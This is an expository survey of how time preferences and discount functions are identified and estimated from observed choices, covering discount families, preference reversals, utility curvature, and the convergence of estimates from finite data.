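# Learning time preferences from observed choices: identification, sample size and the role of the discount function

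## Payoff plans, discounting and what choice data show

Time preferences describe how an agent trades off payoffs at different dates, such as how much it would give up this year to have more next year. They matter in areas such as saving, health and climate policy. Nobody can observe them directly, so economists, psychologists and computer scientists infer them from choices. In *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, Chase and Prasad (2018) describe the basic setting, in which an analyst watches an agent choose between plans that pay different amounts at different dates and tries to infer the preference behind the choices.

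The subject goes back to 1834, when the Scottish economist John Rae asked why some nations accumulate more wealth than others. He listed several motives, including self-restraint, the wish to leave something to others and the uncertainty of life. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) trace how later economists reworked these motives until Paul Samuelson combined them into a single number, the discount rate, in 1937. His model, or a variant of it, is still the usual starting point.

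### Plans, preferences and choices

A payoff plan lists one payoff for each of T dates, from date 0 (the present) to date T−1. Suppose there are three dates, a year apart. Plan A = (30, 0, 80) pays 30 now, nothing next year and 80 the year after. Plan B = (50, 50, 0) pays 50 now and 50 next year. A pays more in total, but B pays sooner.

The agent's preference relation is its ranking of all pairs of plans, including ties. The analyst never sees the whole relation, only pairwise choice data, which record the pairs offered and the plan the agent chose from each.

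An agent that chooses A over B must like A at least as much as B, but may be indifferent between them. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) point out in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* that an agent indifferent between all plans could have produced any record of choices. The analyst therefore has to restrict the preferences under consideration to learn anything from the data.

### The discounted-utility formula

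The most common restriction is the discounted-utility model. It gives each plan x = (x₀, x₁, …) the value

U(x) = Σ D(t)·u(xₜ), summed over t = 0, 1, …, T−1,

and the agent takes the plan with the higher value. The utility function u gives the value of receiving an amount at once, and its curvature describes how fast extra amounts lose value. The discount function D(t) is the weight on a payoff t periods away. Setting D(0) = 1 costs nothing, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking of plans unchanged.

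Analysts usually also fix a discount family, the set of discount functions they allow. The table gives one member of each of the four families that recur in the literature, with the values of A and B under linear utility, u(x) = x.

| Family | D(t) | Parameters | Example | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | δ^t | δ | δ = 0.95 | 102.2 | 97.5 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 now, βδ^t later | β, δ | β = 0.8, δ = 0.98 | 91.5 | 89.2 |
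| Hyperbolic | 1/(1+kt) | k | k = 0.1 | 96.7 | 95.5 |
| Any decreasing function | D(1) > D(2) > … | one weight per future date | D(1) = 0.9, D(2) = 0.85 | 98.0 | 95.0 |

The exponential family reduces value by the same factor δ for each period of delay. The hyperbolic family, which psychologists favour, discounts steeply over short delays and shallowly over long ones. The quasi-hyperbolic family approximates that pattern by keeping δ and adding one parameter, β, which is below 1 and reduces the value of everything that is not immediate. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the quasi-hyperbolic family in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of the next, and economists later applied it to a person's conflict with their future self.

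Now suppose the agent takes A. With linear utility, this means 30 + 80D(2) ≥ 50 + 50D(1). In the exponential family, the condition is 8δ² − 5δ − 2 ≥ 0, which holds when δ is at least about 0.902, so a single choice rules out nine tenths of the possible values of δ. But this inference depends heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions. All four agents in the table take A, so the analyst cannot use this choice to distinguish the families. The inference also depends on the curvature of the utility function. If u(x) is the square root of x, an exponential agent with δ = 0.95 takes B, by 13.79 to 13.55, because B spreads the money more evenly. Under that utility function, a choice of A would imply that δ is above 0.974.

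The number of parameters in a family of discount functions is a poor guide to the range of choices it can fit. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, compared a two-parameter form of hyperbolic discounting with constant sensitivity, another two-parameter family, which also allows impatience to increase with delay. In simulations, constant sensitivity fit hyperbolic data so closely that standard selection criteria selected it too often.

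Summing payoffs across dates also assumes that the value of a payoff at one date doesn't depend on payoffs at other dates. Under this assumption, having eaten Italian food last night has no bearing on tonight's choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise such a sum. Economists adopted the model anyway because it was simple. According to Frederick and colleagues, it gained further support in 1960, when Tjalling Koopmans derived it from a set of plausible-looking axioms.

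A low weight on the future can have several causes. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019) lists the chance of dying before the payoff arrives, an inability to foresee the future accurately, and a pure preference for having things sooner. Choices between plans depend on the combined weight, so separating its causes takes other evidence.

### Preference reversals

The families differ most visibly in whether an agent sticks to its plans. A quasi-hyperbolic agent with β = 0.7, δ = 0.99 per day and linear utility prefers 100 today to 110 tomorrow, because the later payment is worth only 0.7 × 0.99 × 110 = 76.2 to it. If both payments are pushed back by 30 days, the 100 is worth 0.7 × 0.99³⁰ × 100 = 51.8 and the 110 is worth 0.7 × 0.99³¹ × 110 = 56.4, so the agent plans to wait for the 110. The factor β now applies to both payments and cancels, and the extra day reduces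 a payment's value by only one per cent. Thirty days later, when the 100 is due at once, the agent again values the payments at 100 and 76.2 and takes the 100 instead of waiting as planned.

Only exponential discounting rules out such reversals, provided the agent applies the same discount function whenever it chooses. At date 0, the agent values one unit at date t+1 as much as D(t+1)/D(t) units at date t. Once date t arrives, the same payoffs are zero and one period away, and the exchange rate is D(1)/D(0) = D(1). If these rates differ, some pair of payoffs has a ratio between them, and the agent reverses on that pair. Avoiding every reversal therefore requires D(t+1) = D(1)·D(t) for all t, which gives D(t) = D(1)^t, or exponential discounting with δ = D(1). In the example, the rate is 0.99 in advance and 0.693 once the earlier date arrives, so the agent reverses whenever the later payment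 is between about 101 and 144.

Robert Strotz established this result in 1955. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) extended it to agents whose discount function changes with age. Such an agent is consistent exactly when, at each later age, its weights on the remaining dates are proportional to its original weights on those dates. An agent that values all payoffs equally up to a fixed calendar date and ignores later ones therefore never changes its plans, even though its discounting is not exponential.

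The assumption that the discount function is stable matters when interpreting choice data. Frederick and colleagues point out that the classic experiments found reversals within one sitting. The same people preferred $100 now to $110 tomorrow, and $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. After 30 days, they would switch to the $100 if their discount function stayed the same, but choices made in one sitting cannot show whether it would.

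### Naive and sophisticated agents

*Doing It Now or Later*, a 1999 paper by the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin, compares two kinds of agent whose preferences change over time. A naive agent believes its future preferences will match its present ones, while a sophisticated agent knows exactly how they will change and plans around it. The two can behave differently even if they have identical β and δ. Faced with an unpleasant task, the naive agent may put it off again and again, each time expecting to do it tomorrow, while the sophisticated agent foresees the consequences of delay and acts sooner. Only a sophisticated agent has reason to pay for a commitment device, which removes some of its own later options. O'Donoghue and Rabin think that real people show elements of both.

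Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example, again with three dates. Buying a gym membership costs 1, exercising at the next date costs 16, and the benefit at the date after that is 30. The agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. At the first date, buying the membership and then exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which beats going home for 0. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the agent prefers to go home.

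A naive agent buys a gym membership and never exercises. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would not exercise, so it does not buy one. Skalse and Abate add a resolute agent, which holds to its original preferences, buys the membership and exercises. All three have the same rewards and discount function, but an analyst who sees the sophisticated agent decline the membership could easily conclude that it does not value fitness at all.

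An agent that fails to foresee its own changes of mind can lose a great deal. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that looks only one step ahead and can take a reward of 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, with the reward continuing to grow as it waits. At every step it plans to collect at the next one, then postpones again, so it never collects anything.

### Identification, consistency and sample size

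"Can the analyst learn the preference?" covers three separate questions. One is identification, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind are compatible with only one preference, or one parameter value. Suppose the analyst can ask a quasi-hyperbolic agent any number of questions, but none involving a payoff due today. Then β multiplies every payoff in every question and cancels. With linear utility, unlimited answers determine δ exactly but leave β unknown. Sometimes unlimited data only narrow a parameter to a range, which is called set identification. For example, if the analyst only ever offered an exponential agent the choice between A and B, the answers would show only whether the agent's δ is above or below 0.902.

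Consistency means that estimates approach the truth as data accumulate. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2018), in *Preference Identification*, argue that identification does not in general guarantee consistency. An infinite list of choices may determine a preference exactly even though every finite part of the list, however long, is compatible with preferences far from it.

A consistent estimator can converge slowly, so a further question is how many choices are enough for a given accuracy. In one formal version of this question, PAC (probably approximately correct) learning, a finite number must be enough whatever distribution the questions come from. Identification does not guarantee precise estimates. For example, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, studied sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic agents who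 make decisions repeatedly over time, and found the discount factors "usually identified, but hard to precisely estimate".

### Predicting choices and recovering parameters

Accuracy can mean predicting choices correctly or estimating δ closely, and neither guarantees the other. If every question offers an exponential agent with linear utility 100 now or 200 next year, and the agent always waits, the analyst can predict all further answers to that question without error but knows only that δ is at least 0.5. An estimate of 0.900 for a true δ of 0.905 is close, but it predicts the wrong choice between A and B, because the threshold value of δ for that choice lies between 0.900 and 0.905.

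When the analyst does not choose the questions, Chase and Prasad prove a bound on the probability that the guessed preference and the true one differ on a new pair from the same source. They also prove a bound on the distance between the estimated parameter and the true one when the analyst chooses the questions.

Many utility functions represent the same preference, so recovering utility requires a further convention. For a certain class of preferences, *Recovering utility* (2023) sets each bundle's utility equal to the amount in the constant bundle that the agent likes equally well. The exponential agent in the table likes plan A as much as receiving 35.8 at every date, and plan B as much as receiving 34.2 at every date.

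The difference between predicting choices and recovering preferences matters most to anyone who acts on an agent's behalf. A shop needs only predictions to forecast sales, but an adviser choosing a pension for a client faces trade-offs the client has never made, and so needs to know the weights behind the client's choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

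Online platforms face the same difficulty when they treat use as a sign of satisfaction. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models users with inconsistent preferences, and in that model some changes to content raise engagement while making users less happy. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, want AI assistants to fit each user's long-term goals and not nudge users towards short-sighted choices.

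An assistant that knew β and δ exactly would still not know which of a person's conflicting preferences to serve. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour the long-run preference, meaning how a fully informed person would now want to behave in the future. By that standard, the assistant should get the gym member to exercise, even though on the day the member would rather go home.

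## What unlimited choice data can and cannot identify

With unlimited questions and an agent that never makes mistakes, the analyst can learn the agent's preference under weak assumptions. Chambers and colleagues prove this for continuous preferences, in which a strict ranking of two plans stays the same after any small enough change to either plan. Suppose the analyst knows how the agent ranks a countable set of plans that comes arbitrarily close to every plan, such as all plans whose payoffs are fractions. Then only one continuous preference over all plans fits these rankings. The analyst does not need to assume a discount family, or even that the agent discounts.

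Different values of δ, β and u can describe the same preference, so no further choices can distinguish between them. This problem arises when the agent chooses between single payments and largely disappears when the agent chooses between plans with several payments.

### Single dated rewards

A dated reward (x, t) is one payment of x at date t, with nothing at any other date. For example, a choice between $100 now and $110 tomorrow is a choice between two dated rewards. If u(0) = 0, the discounted-utility model gives a dated reward the value D(t)·u(x).

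In *Time Preference*, Fishburn and Rubinstein (1982) worked out which rankings of dated rewards fit exponential discounting. In *Choice Over Time*, Manzini and Mariotti (2007) restate the result for gains, using five axioms. The first two are that the agent can rank all dated rewards without cycles and that this ranking is continuous. The next two are that the agent prefers more money to less at any given date and prefers to receive a given amount sooner. The fifth is stationarity, which means that if the agent is indifferent between a smaller payment and a larger, later one, it stays indifferent when both payments move by the same length of time.

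An agent that satisfies these axioms ranks dated rewards by δ^t·u(x). The agent's choices do not identify δ, because for any δ between 0 and 1, some utility function reproduces them exactly.

Raising positive numbers to a positive power c keeps them in the same order, so δ^t·u(x) is at least δ^s·u(y) exactly when (δ^c)^t·u(x)^c is at least (δ^c)^s·u(y)^c. The second comparison is also exponential discounting, with discount factor δ^c and utility function u^c. In *Delay aversion*, Benoît and Ok (2007) give the power that turns one discount factor, δ, into another, δ′, as c = ln δ′/ln δ, which is positive for any two discount factors between 0 and 1.

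If δ = 0.9, u(x) = x and c = 2, the new description has δ = 0.81 and u(x) = x². In a choice between 100 now and 120 next period, the original description gives values of 100 and 108, and the new one gives their squares, 10,000 and 11,664. Both predict that the agent waits, and they agree on every other pair of dated rewards too. The analyst could even describe this agent as almost perfectly patient, with δ = 0.99, by using the utility function x^0.095. Under that function, ten times as much money gives only about 25 per cent more utility.

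Taking the log of δ^t·u(x) and dividing by ln(1/δ) gives a value of the form v(x) − t, in which δ no longer appears separately. The function v measures money in units of time: v(120) − v(100) is the longest delay the agent would accept to get 120 instead of 100. Choices between dated payments determine these delays, but not how much of each delay is due to the agent's patience and how much to the value it places on the extra money. Manzini and Mariotti say that applied work often neglects this point. To interpret δ as a measure of impatience, the analyst needs some other way to determine u.

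### The same test for each discount family

The same test applies to any discount family. If the family contains D^c whenever it contains D, dated rewards cannot determine all its parameters. The table shows the result when time is continuous, utility is unrestricted and the agent can compare payments at any two dates. It includes the generalised hyperbola, a two-parameter family that reduces to 1/(1+kt) when a = b = k.

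| Family | D(t) raised to the power c | What dated rewards determine |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | (δ^c)^t | Nothing about the value of δ |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 now, β^c·(δ^c)^t later | The ratio ln β/ln δ |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1+kt)^c, outside the family unless c = 1 | k |
| Generalised hyperbola, (1+at)^(−b/a) | (1+at)^(−cb/a) | a, but not b |
| Any decreasing function | D(t)^c | D, up to a power |

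In the quasi-hyperbolic family, an agent with β = 0.8, δ = 0.95 and linear utility makes the same choices between single dated payments as one with β = 0.64, δ = 0.9025 and utility x². Raising utility to a power c multiplies both ln β and ln δ by c, so the ratio ln β / ln δ does not change. Bleichrodt, Potter van Loon and Prelec (2022), in *Beta-Delta or Delta-Tau?*, call this ratio τ and propose it as a measure of time inconsistency. Since β = δ^τ, the weight βδ^t equals δ^(t+τ), so the agent treats every delayed payment as if it came τ periods later.

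The ratio also measures how long the agent is vulnerable to temptation. In their example, an agent with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.84 per month expects a reward worth 60 units of utility in month 12, and at some point before then it can take 25 units instead. The agent will take the offer if it comes before month 7, as its present self wants, and refuse it if it comes after month 11. In the four months between, it will take the 25 units although its present self wants it to wait. The ratio gives the same length, since ln 0.5/ln 0.84 is about 4. The analyst can therefore learn from choices over dated rewards how long the agent is vulnerable, but not the value of β.

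Bleichrodt, Potter van Loon and Prelec argue that β is a poor measure of self-control problems anyway. They compare two agents with β = 1/2, one with δ = 1/3 and the other with δ = 2/3. Tomorrow, both will choose 25 units immediately over 60 units a day later. Today, the agent with δ = 1/3 discounts the 60 units to 20 for the extra day, so it is content with that future choice. The agent with δ = 2/3 discounts them only to 40, so it would like to commit itself to waiting.

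In the hyperbolic form 1/(1 + kt), by contrast, dated choices identify k, but only if the exponent on 1 + kt is assumed to be −1. Under that assumption, another member of the family would make the same dated choices only if (1 + kt)^c equalled 1 + k′t at every t. The right side is a straight line in t, and the left side is a straight line only when c = 1, so k′ must equal k. Without the assumption, an agent with D(t) = 1/(1 + 0.1t) and linear utility makes the same dated choices as one with D(t) = 1/(1 + 0.1t)² and utility x². At a delay of ten periods, their weights are 0.5 and 0.25. An analyst who assumes the one-parameter form will report k = 0.1 and a weight of 0.5 for either agent, and no dated choice could contradict the report.

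Without that assumption, the analyst can still identify a in the generalised hyperbola, but not b. Manzini and Mariotti interpret a as the departure from constant discounting and b as a discount rate, so the analyst learns how the agent's impatience changes with delay, but not how impatient it is overall. As a approaches zero, the function approaches the exponential e^(−bt).

Fishburn and Rubinstein's second theorem covers agents that violate stationarity. It allows any decreasing D and replaces stationarity with an axiom called Thomsen separability. Under this axiom, if an agent is indifferent between x at date t and y at date s, and between y at date r and z at date t, it must also be indifferent between x at date r and z at date s. Values of the form D(t)·u(x) satisfy the axiom, which can be shown by multiplying the two equalities and cancelling the common terms. Manzini and Mariotti doubt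 that the axiom is much more convincing than stationarity, so even giving each date a single weight is an assumption. They describe a model by Efe Ok and Yusufcan Masatlioglu that drops this assumption and attaches a discount to each pair of dates instead.

An analyst can also rule out the power transformation by assuming a utility function. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) assumes that a reward of X at time t is worth X·d(t), which is linear in money, so dated choices determine d up to scale. One of its theorems relates how far an agent's choices depart from stationarity to how far d is from some exponential function γ^t, measured by log(d(t)/γ^t). An agent whose choices are nearly stationary therefore has a nearly exponential discount function. If the agent's true utility is a power of money, the discount function is still nearly exponential, but the estimate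 of γ is wrong.

### Why plans with several payments help

An agent with utility √x and δ = 0.9 makes the same choices between dated rewards as an agent with linear utility and δ = 0.81, because squaring the first agent's values gives the second's. A single choice between 81 now plus 100 next period, and 250 now, is enough to distinguish them. The square-root agent values the options at 9 + 9 = 18 and 15.8, so it takes the two payments. The linear agent values them at 81 + 81 = 162 and 250, so it takes the single payment.

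Squaring the total value of every plan still leaves the square-root agent's ranking unchanged, but the result is no longer a sum with one term for each date:

(√x₀ + 0.9√x₁)² = x₀ + 0.81x₁ + 1.8√(x₀x₁).

The first two terms are the linear agent's valuation. The last term depends on both payments together, so the discounted-utility formula cannot include it. This term is zero whenever one of the payments is zero, which is why the two agents agree on dated rewards. It is positive for a plan that spreads the money over both dates, and leaving it out can change the ranking.

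The same holds for every transformation except a change of scale or origin. Suppose that V₀(x₀) + V₁(x₁) + … and W₀(x₀) + W₁(x₁) + … rank all plans the same way, that payoffs and values vary continuously, and that at least two dates matter to the agent. Then Wₜ = c·Vₜ + dₜ at every date, where the constant dₜ can differ between dates but c is the same positive number throughout. This is the uniqueness of additive representations, a standard result in measurement theory.

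In the discounted-utility model, Vₜ(x) = D(t)·u(x). The analyst can therefore multiply u by a positive number or add a constant to it, but can make no other change to it. For any payoff x that the agent values more than nothing, the discount function is

D(t) = [Vₜ(x) − Vₜ(0)] / [V₀(x) − V₀(0)].

Adding constants does not affect the differences, and c cancels from the ratio. The weights are unique up to a common scale, which the convention D(0) = 1 fixes.

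The analyst can make this measurement by asking questions. The square-root agent is indifferent between (0, 100) and (81, 0), and also between (81, 100) and (324, 0). Raising today's payment from 0 to 81 and raising it from 81 to 324 each make up exactly for losing 100 next period, so the two increases add the same utility, whatever the value of D(1). The next step goes from 324 to 729. These equal steps in utility trace out the square-root curve, and replacing the payment of 100 with a smaller one gives a finer grid. For the linear agent, the same procedure gives 0, 81, 162 and 243.

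Once the analyst knows u, the indifference between (0, 100) and (81, 0) gives D(1) = √81/√100 = 0.9. Similar questions give D(2), D(3) and so on. The analyst doesn't need to assume a discount family, whereas dated rewards determined k only under a particular formula.

The method assumes that u is the same at every date. An agent that does not discount, but expects ten per cent less utility from any given amount of money next period, would make the same choices as one that discounts next period's utility by ten per cent.

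### Koopmans' axioms

The additive formula restricts the preference. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, studied what follows from simple postulates about the utility of consumption programmes with no last period. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* sets out five of them. Four are that utility is continuous, that it depends on first-period consumption, that first-period and later consumption can each be ranked without regard to the other, and that a best and a worst programme exist. The other is stationarity, which means that if two programmes begin with the same consumption, removing it and moving everything else one period earlier leaves their ranking unchanged.

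Koopmans derived impatience from these postulates for broad classes of programmes, whereas Fishburn and Rubinstein assumed it as an axiom. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, found gaps in the treatment of discounted utility. Koopmans' conditions unintentionally implied that utility has an upper limit, which rules out even u(x) = x if payoffs can be arbitrarily large.

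Their corrected theorem rests on two main axioms. Preferences must be stationary, and trade-offs between the first two periods must not depend on later consumption. One of the technical conditions, which they call tail robustness, requires that a sufficiently remote future have little influence on a preference. The axioms and technical conditions all hold exactly when the agent maximises exponentially discounted utility. The discount factor, which they write as ρ, is then unique, and u is unique up to scale and origin.

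The proof derives the discount factor from stationarity. Applying stationarity repeatedly extends the independence of the first two periods to every group of periods, which yields an additive sum V₁ + V₂ + …. Stationarity also means that delaying programmes by one period does not change how the agent ranks them, so V₂ + V₃ + … and V₁ + V₂ + … represent the same ranking. By the uniqueness result, once the origins are aligned, each Vₜ₊₁ must equal ρVₜ, where the discount factor ρ is the same for every t.

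The last step is to show that ρ is below 1. A programme with constant consumption α consists of one period of α followed by the same programme again, so its value R(α) must equal u(α) + ρR(α). If ρ were 1, u(α) would be zero for every α, and the agent would not care about the first period. If ρ were above 1, the agent could prefer cake to bread for any finite number of days and yet prefer bread forever to cake forever, which tail robustness rules out. This argument for impatience fails when there is a fixed last date, but choices between plans still determine the weight of each date.

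Stationarity is the most disputed of these axioms. Manzini and Mariotti report that Fishburn and Rubinstein themselves knew of no persuasive argument for it as a psychological assumption. Without stationarity, D need not be exponential, but an analyst can still recover it from choices between plans as long as the additive formula holds and u is the same at every date.

### The cost of assuming the wrong utility function

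An analyst who observes only choices between dated rewards must assume something about the utility function u. According to Benoît and Ok, every experimental study of personal discount rates they knew of in 2007 assumed that all subjects had the same utility function for money. Linear utility is the simplest such assumption.

Suppose the agent has utility √x and discount factor δ = 0.9. It is indifferent between 100 now and y next period when 0.9√y = 10, which gives y ≈ 123.5. An analyst who assumes linear utility divides 100 by 123.5 and infers a discount factor of 0.81. Cohen and colleagues point out that such choices directly measure a required rate of return, here 23.5 per cent per period, and that converting it into a discount function requires a model. An analyst who used the agent's true utility function would infer the correct discount factor of 0.9, which is a discount rate of 11.1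 per cent.

More generally, if u(x) = x^r, the analyst infers δ^(1/r) instead of δ. With mild curvature (r = 0.8), the analyst estimates a true δ of 0.9 as 0.877. The error grows with the horizon, and at ten periods the square-root agent's true discount weight is 0.35 while the analyst's estimate is 0.12. A quasi-hyperbolic agent with utility √x and β = 0.8 would seem to have β = 0.64, so part of its apparent present bias would come from the curvature of its utility.

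The wrong model fits every dated choice of an exponential agent of this kind perfectly, whatever the amounts and delays, so the analyst cannot detect the mistake from the data. The mistake is detectable if the agent is hyperbolic, with k = 0.1 and utility √x. An analyst who assumes linear utility would then infer k = 0.21 from choices at a delay of one period and k = 0.30 at a delay of ten. The change in k would show that some assumption was wrong, but the analyst could reject the hyperbolic form and keep linear utility.

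The error harms the agent when someone uses the estimate to choose a plan for it. Suppose an adviser has to divide 1,000 between now and next period for the square-root agent. The adviser believes that utility is linear and δ is 0.81, and so pays out everything now. The agent would have preferred about 552 now and 448 next period, a plan it values at 42.5, compared with 31.6 for the adviser's plan. Paying everything now is as bad for the agent as losing 45 per cent of the money and dividing the rest as it wishes.

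Even when the analyst knows δ exactly, the curvature of utility affects how a person spreads consumption over time. Benoît and Ok compare a person with linear utility and a high δ with a person who has utility √x and a lower δ. Given a fixed sum to allocate over time, the first person consumes it all immediately and the second spreads it out, even though δ alone would rank the first as more patient.

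Benoît and Ok therefore propose comparing people by their choices. Person A is more delay averse than person B if A prefers an earlier increase in consumption to a later one whenever B does. Under exponential discounting, a more delay-averse person must have a lower δ, but a lower δ does not guarantee greater delay aversion.

### Measuring discounting without knowing utility

Some experiments measure the curvature of utility separately, but choosing the plans carefully can make this unnecessary. Webb (2026), in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, considers plans that deliver a good outcome g during one interval and a baseline outcome b at all other times. The value of each plan is the value of receiving b throughout, plus u(g) − u(b) times the total weight of the interval. When the agent compares two intervals, the factor u(g) − u(b) is the same for both and cancels, so the analyst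 only needs to know that the agent prefers g to b.

The analyst can look for the date m at which the agent is indifferent between having g from now until m and having g from m onwards. The time before m then carries half of the total weight. Dividing each half in the same way yields more points on the discount function. An exponential agent with δ = 0.9 per year would be indifferent at about 6.6 years, whatever its utility function.

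The method works best when the analyst can divide time finely. With three dates, two outcomes and a decreasing D, the only informative question is whether the agent prefers g now or g at both later dates. The answer shows whether D(1) + D(2) is above or below 1, so even unlimited repetition would only set-identify D.

Webb developed the framework for public bodies that keep a fixed schedule of discount rates while the people in charge, and their tastes, change. Because utility cancels out, an analyst could still measure the same discount function after such a change by choosing two new outcomes, one that the current decision maker ranks as good and one that they rank as baseline.

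In *Axiomatization and Measurement of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, Montiel Olea and Strzalecki (2014) give another way to separate quasi-hyperbolic discounting from the curvature of utility. They build their axioms around what they call annuity compensations and derive from them an experimental design that achieves this separation.

All these methods require the analyst to control what the agent receives and when. An analyst who only observes repeated everyday decisions has no such control, and *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) notes that these choices do not identify the discount factor without further restrictions.

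## When estimates from finite data converge to the true preference

If an analyst knows how an agent ranks every plan in a countable dense set, only one continuous preference fits. Real data are finite, so the analyst has to estimate the rest of the preference. A natural method is to pick any preference that fits all the choices observed so far, and to pick again as more come in. Chambers and colleagues show that these estimates can stay far from the true preference no matter how many choices the analyst observes.

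The method can fail because continuity guarantees only that a strict ranking of two plans survives small enough changes to either, without specifying how small. A dense set always contains a pair of plans close enough for the ranking to carry over. But with finitely many answers, a continuous preference can take any form between the plans that the analyst has tested.

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2021), in *Supplement to “Recovering Preferences from Finite Data”*, give an extreme example in which the alternatives are amounts between 0 and 1. After n questions, the analyst chooses a utility function whose values at the tested amounts lie between −1/2 and 1/2 and match the agent's ranking. Between each pair of neighbouring tested amounts, the function rises to 1 a third of the way along and falls to −1 at two thirds. The function fits every answer. But as the tested amounts fill the interval,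 every amount comes to have a peak and a trough right beside it, so the estimates converge to total indifference, whatever the agent's true preference is.

In principle, an analyst could collect the infinite list of choices with a single lottery. The agent would commit to a choice from every pair on a numbered list, and the analyst would draw pair k with probability 1/2^k and give the agent the option they chose. But the twentieth pair would come up about once in a million draws, so the agent would have little reason to think about it. In practice, the analyst needs assumptions that make finite data informative.

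### Three conditions

The notation x ≽ y means that the agent likes x at least as much as y, and x ≻ y means that it strictly prefers x. A preference is the set of pairs (x, y) with x ≽ y, and two preferences are close if every pair in either set lies near some pair in the other. Estimates converge to the true preference when the distance between their sets and the true one shrinks to zero. If x ≻ y, every estimate close enough to the true preference also ranks x strictly above y.

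Chambers and colleagues prove convergence under three main conditions. One is local strictness, which rules out thick bands of indifference. Whenever x ≽ y, there must be plans x′ and y′, as near to x and y as one likes, with x′ ≻ y′. An agent that wants more money at every date satisfies this, because adding any small amount to each payoff in x makes it strictly better than y. The condition fails for an agent that regards all amounts between 40 and 60 as equally good, since it is indifferent between any amount near 50 and any amount near 55.

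Local strictness matters because a choice never reveals a tie. If the agent with the thick band always happens to take the larger amount, no number of questions would distinguish it from an agent that really prefers more. But two different locally strict preferences always rank some pair in strictly opposite ways. By continuity, they also disagree on all nearby pairs, so a sufficiently fine set of questions will include a pair that separates them.

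The plans offered in the experiments must therefore eventually come close to every possible plan, and the analyst must eventually compare every pair of plans offered. For example, an analyst could list all plans whose payoffs are fractions and test the pairs one by one. If the experiment left a whole region of plans untested, the agent's tastes there would remain unknown unless the assumed class of preferences was narrow enough to infer them from the agent's other choices.

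The remaining condition is that the class of preferences the analyst considers must be closed, meaning that a convergent sequence of preferences in the class has its limit in the class too. This sounds like a technicality, but estimates can go wrong without it. Take amounts between 0 and 1 again, and an agent that always prefers more. Let the analyst allow every locally strict preference and ask only about amounts above zero. Consider the utility functions

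u_k(x) = 1 − kx for x ≤ 1/k, and u_k(x) = (kx − 1)/(k − 1) for x > 1/k.

Each function starts at 1, falls to 0 at x = 1/k and then rises back to 1 at x = 1. Suppose the smallest amount offered so far is 0.01. The function with k = 200 has its low point at 0.005, so every amount offered lies on the rising part and it fits every choice. But it ranks getting nothing as high as getting the maximum.

A later choice between 0.001 and 0.004 would refute this function, because the agent takes 0.004 and u₂₀₀ is higher at 0.001. The analyst could then switch to k = 2,000 and again fit everything. Every wrong preference in the sequence eventually fails, but at any point some remain that the data have not ruled out. In the limit, the estimates rank all positive amounts correctly but tie zero with each of them. This limit is not locally strict, so it lies outside the class from which the analyst drew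 the estimates.

Requiring that more is better rules out all these functions and lets us infer more from each choice. If an agent takes (40, 60) over (80, 10), it must also prefer any plan that pays more than (40, 60) at both dates to any plan that pays less than (80, 10) at both dates. One choice therefore determines a region of comparisons, and no estimate can oscillate within it.

### Why the estimates have a single limit

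Theorem 1 of Chambers and colleagues covers agents that make no mistakes. Suppose the class is closed and contains only locally strict preferences, the experiments are exhaustive, and for every n the analyst can find a preference in the class that fits the first n choices. Then the fitted preferences converge to a preference in the class, and the limit is the same whichever fitting preference the analyst picks at each stage.

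Let Pₙ be the set of preferences in the class that fit the first n choices. Each new choice can only remove preferences, so P₁ contains P₂, which contains P₃, and so on. Each set is closed and nonempty, and the space of all continuous preferences is compact, so at least one preference belongs to every Pₙ. There cannot be two, since an exhaustive experiment would include a question on which they disagree. The sets therefore shrink to this one preference, and any sequence of estimates taken from them converges to it.

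The argument does not assume that the agent has a preference in its head. Either the choices eventually contradict every preference in the class, or the set of preferences that fit them becomes arbitrarily small. Chambers and colleagues note that this should also suit economists who hold that preferences are nothing more than choices and that a preference over pairs never offered has no meaning of its own. For them, continuity defines the preference over those pairs.

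Even if every estimate is transitive, indifference may not be transitive in the limit, where x can be tied with y and y with z, but not x with z. This can happen when indifference curves squeeze together around a plan that the analyst never offers. Strict preferences remain transitive in the limit, and bounds on how quickly utility changes ensure that indifference does too.

### Agents that make mistakes

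People sometimes choose the plan they like less, so there may be no preference in the class that fits every choice. Chambers and colleagues therefore use the preference that contradicts the fewest choices as their estimate. They call this the Kemeny-minimizing estimator, after a measure of disagreement between rankings.

Suppose an analyst offers an agent 100 now or a larger amount next year, assuming exponential discounting and linear utility. The agent waits for 110, 130 and 150 but takes the 100 over 105, 115 and 120. Waiting for 110 requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.909, while refusing 120 requires δ to be at most 0.833, so no δ fits all six choices. Any δ between 0.769 and 0.833 contradicts only the choice to wait for 110, and every other value contradicts at least two choices. The estimator therefore picks a value in that range and treats the choice to wait for 110 as a mistake.

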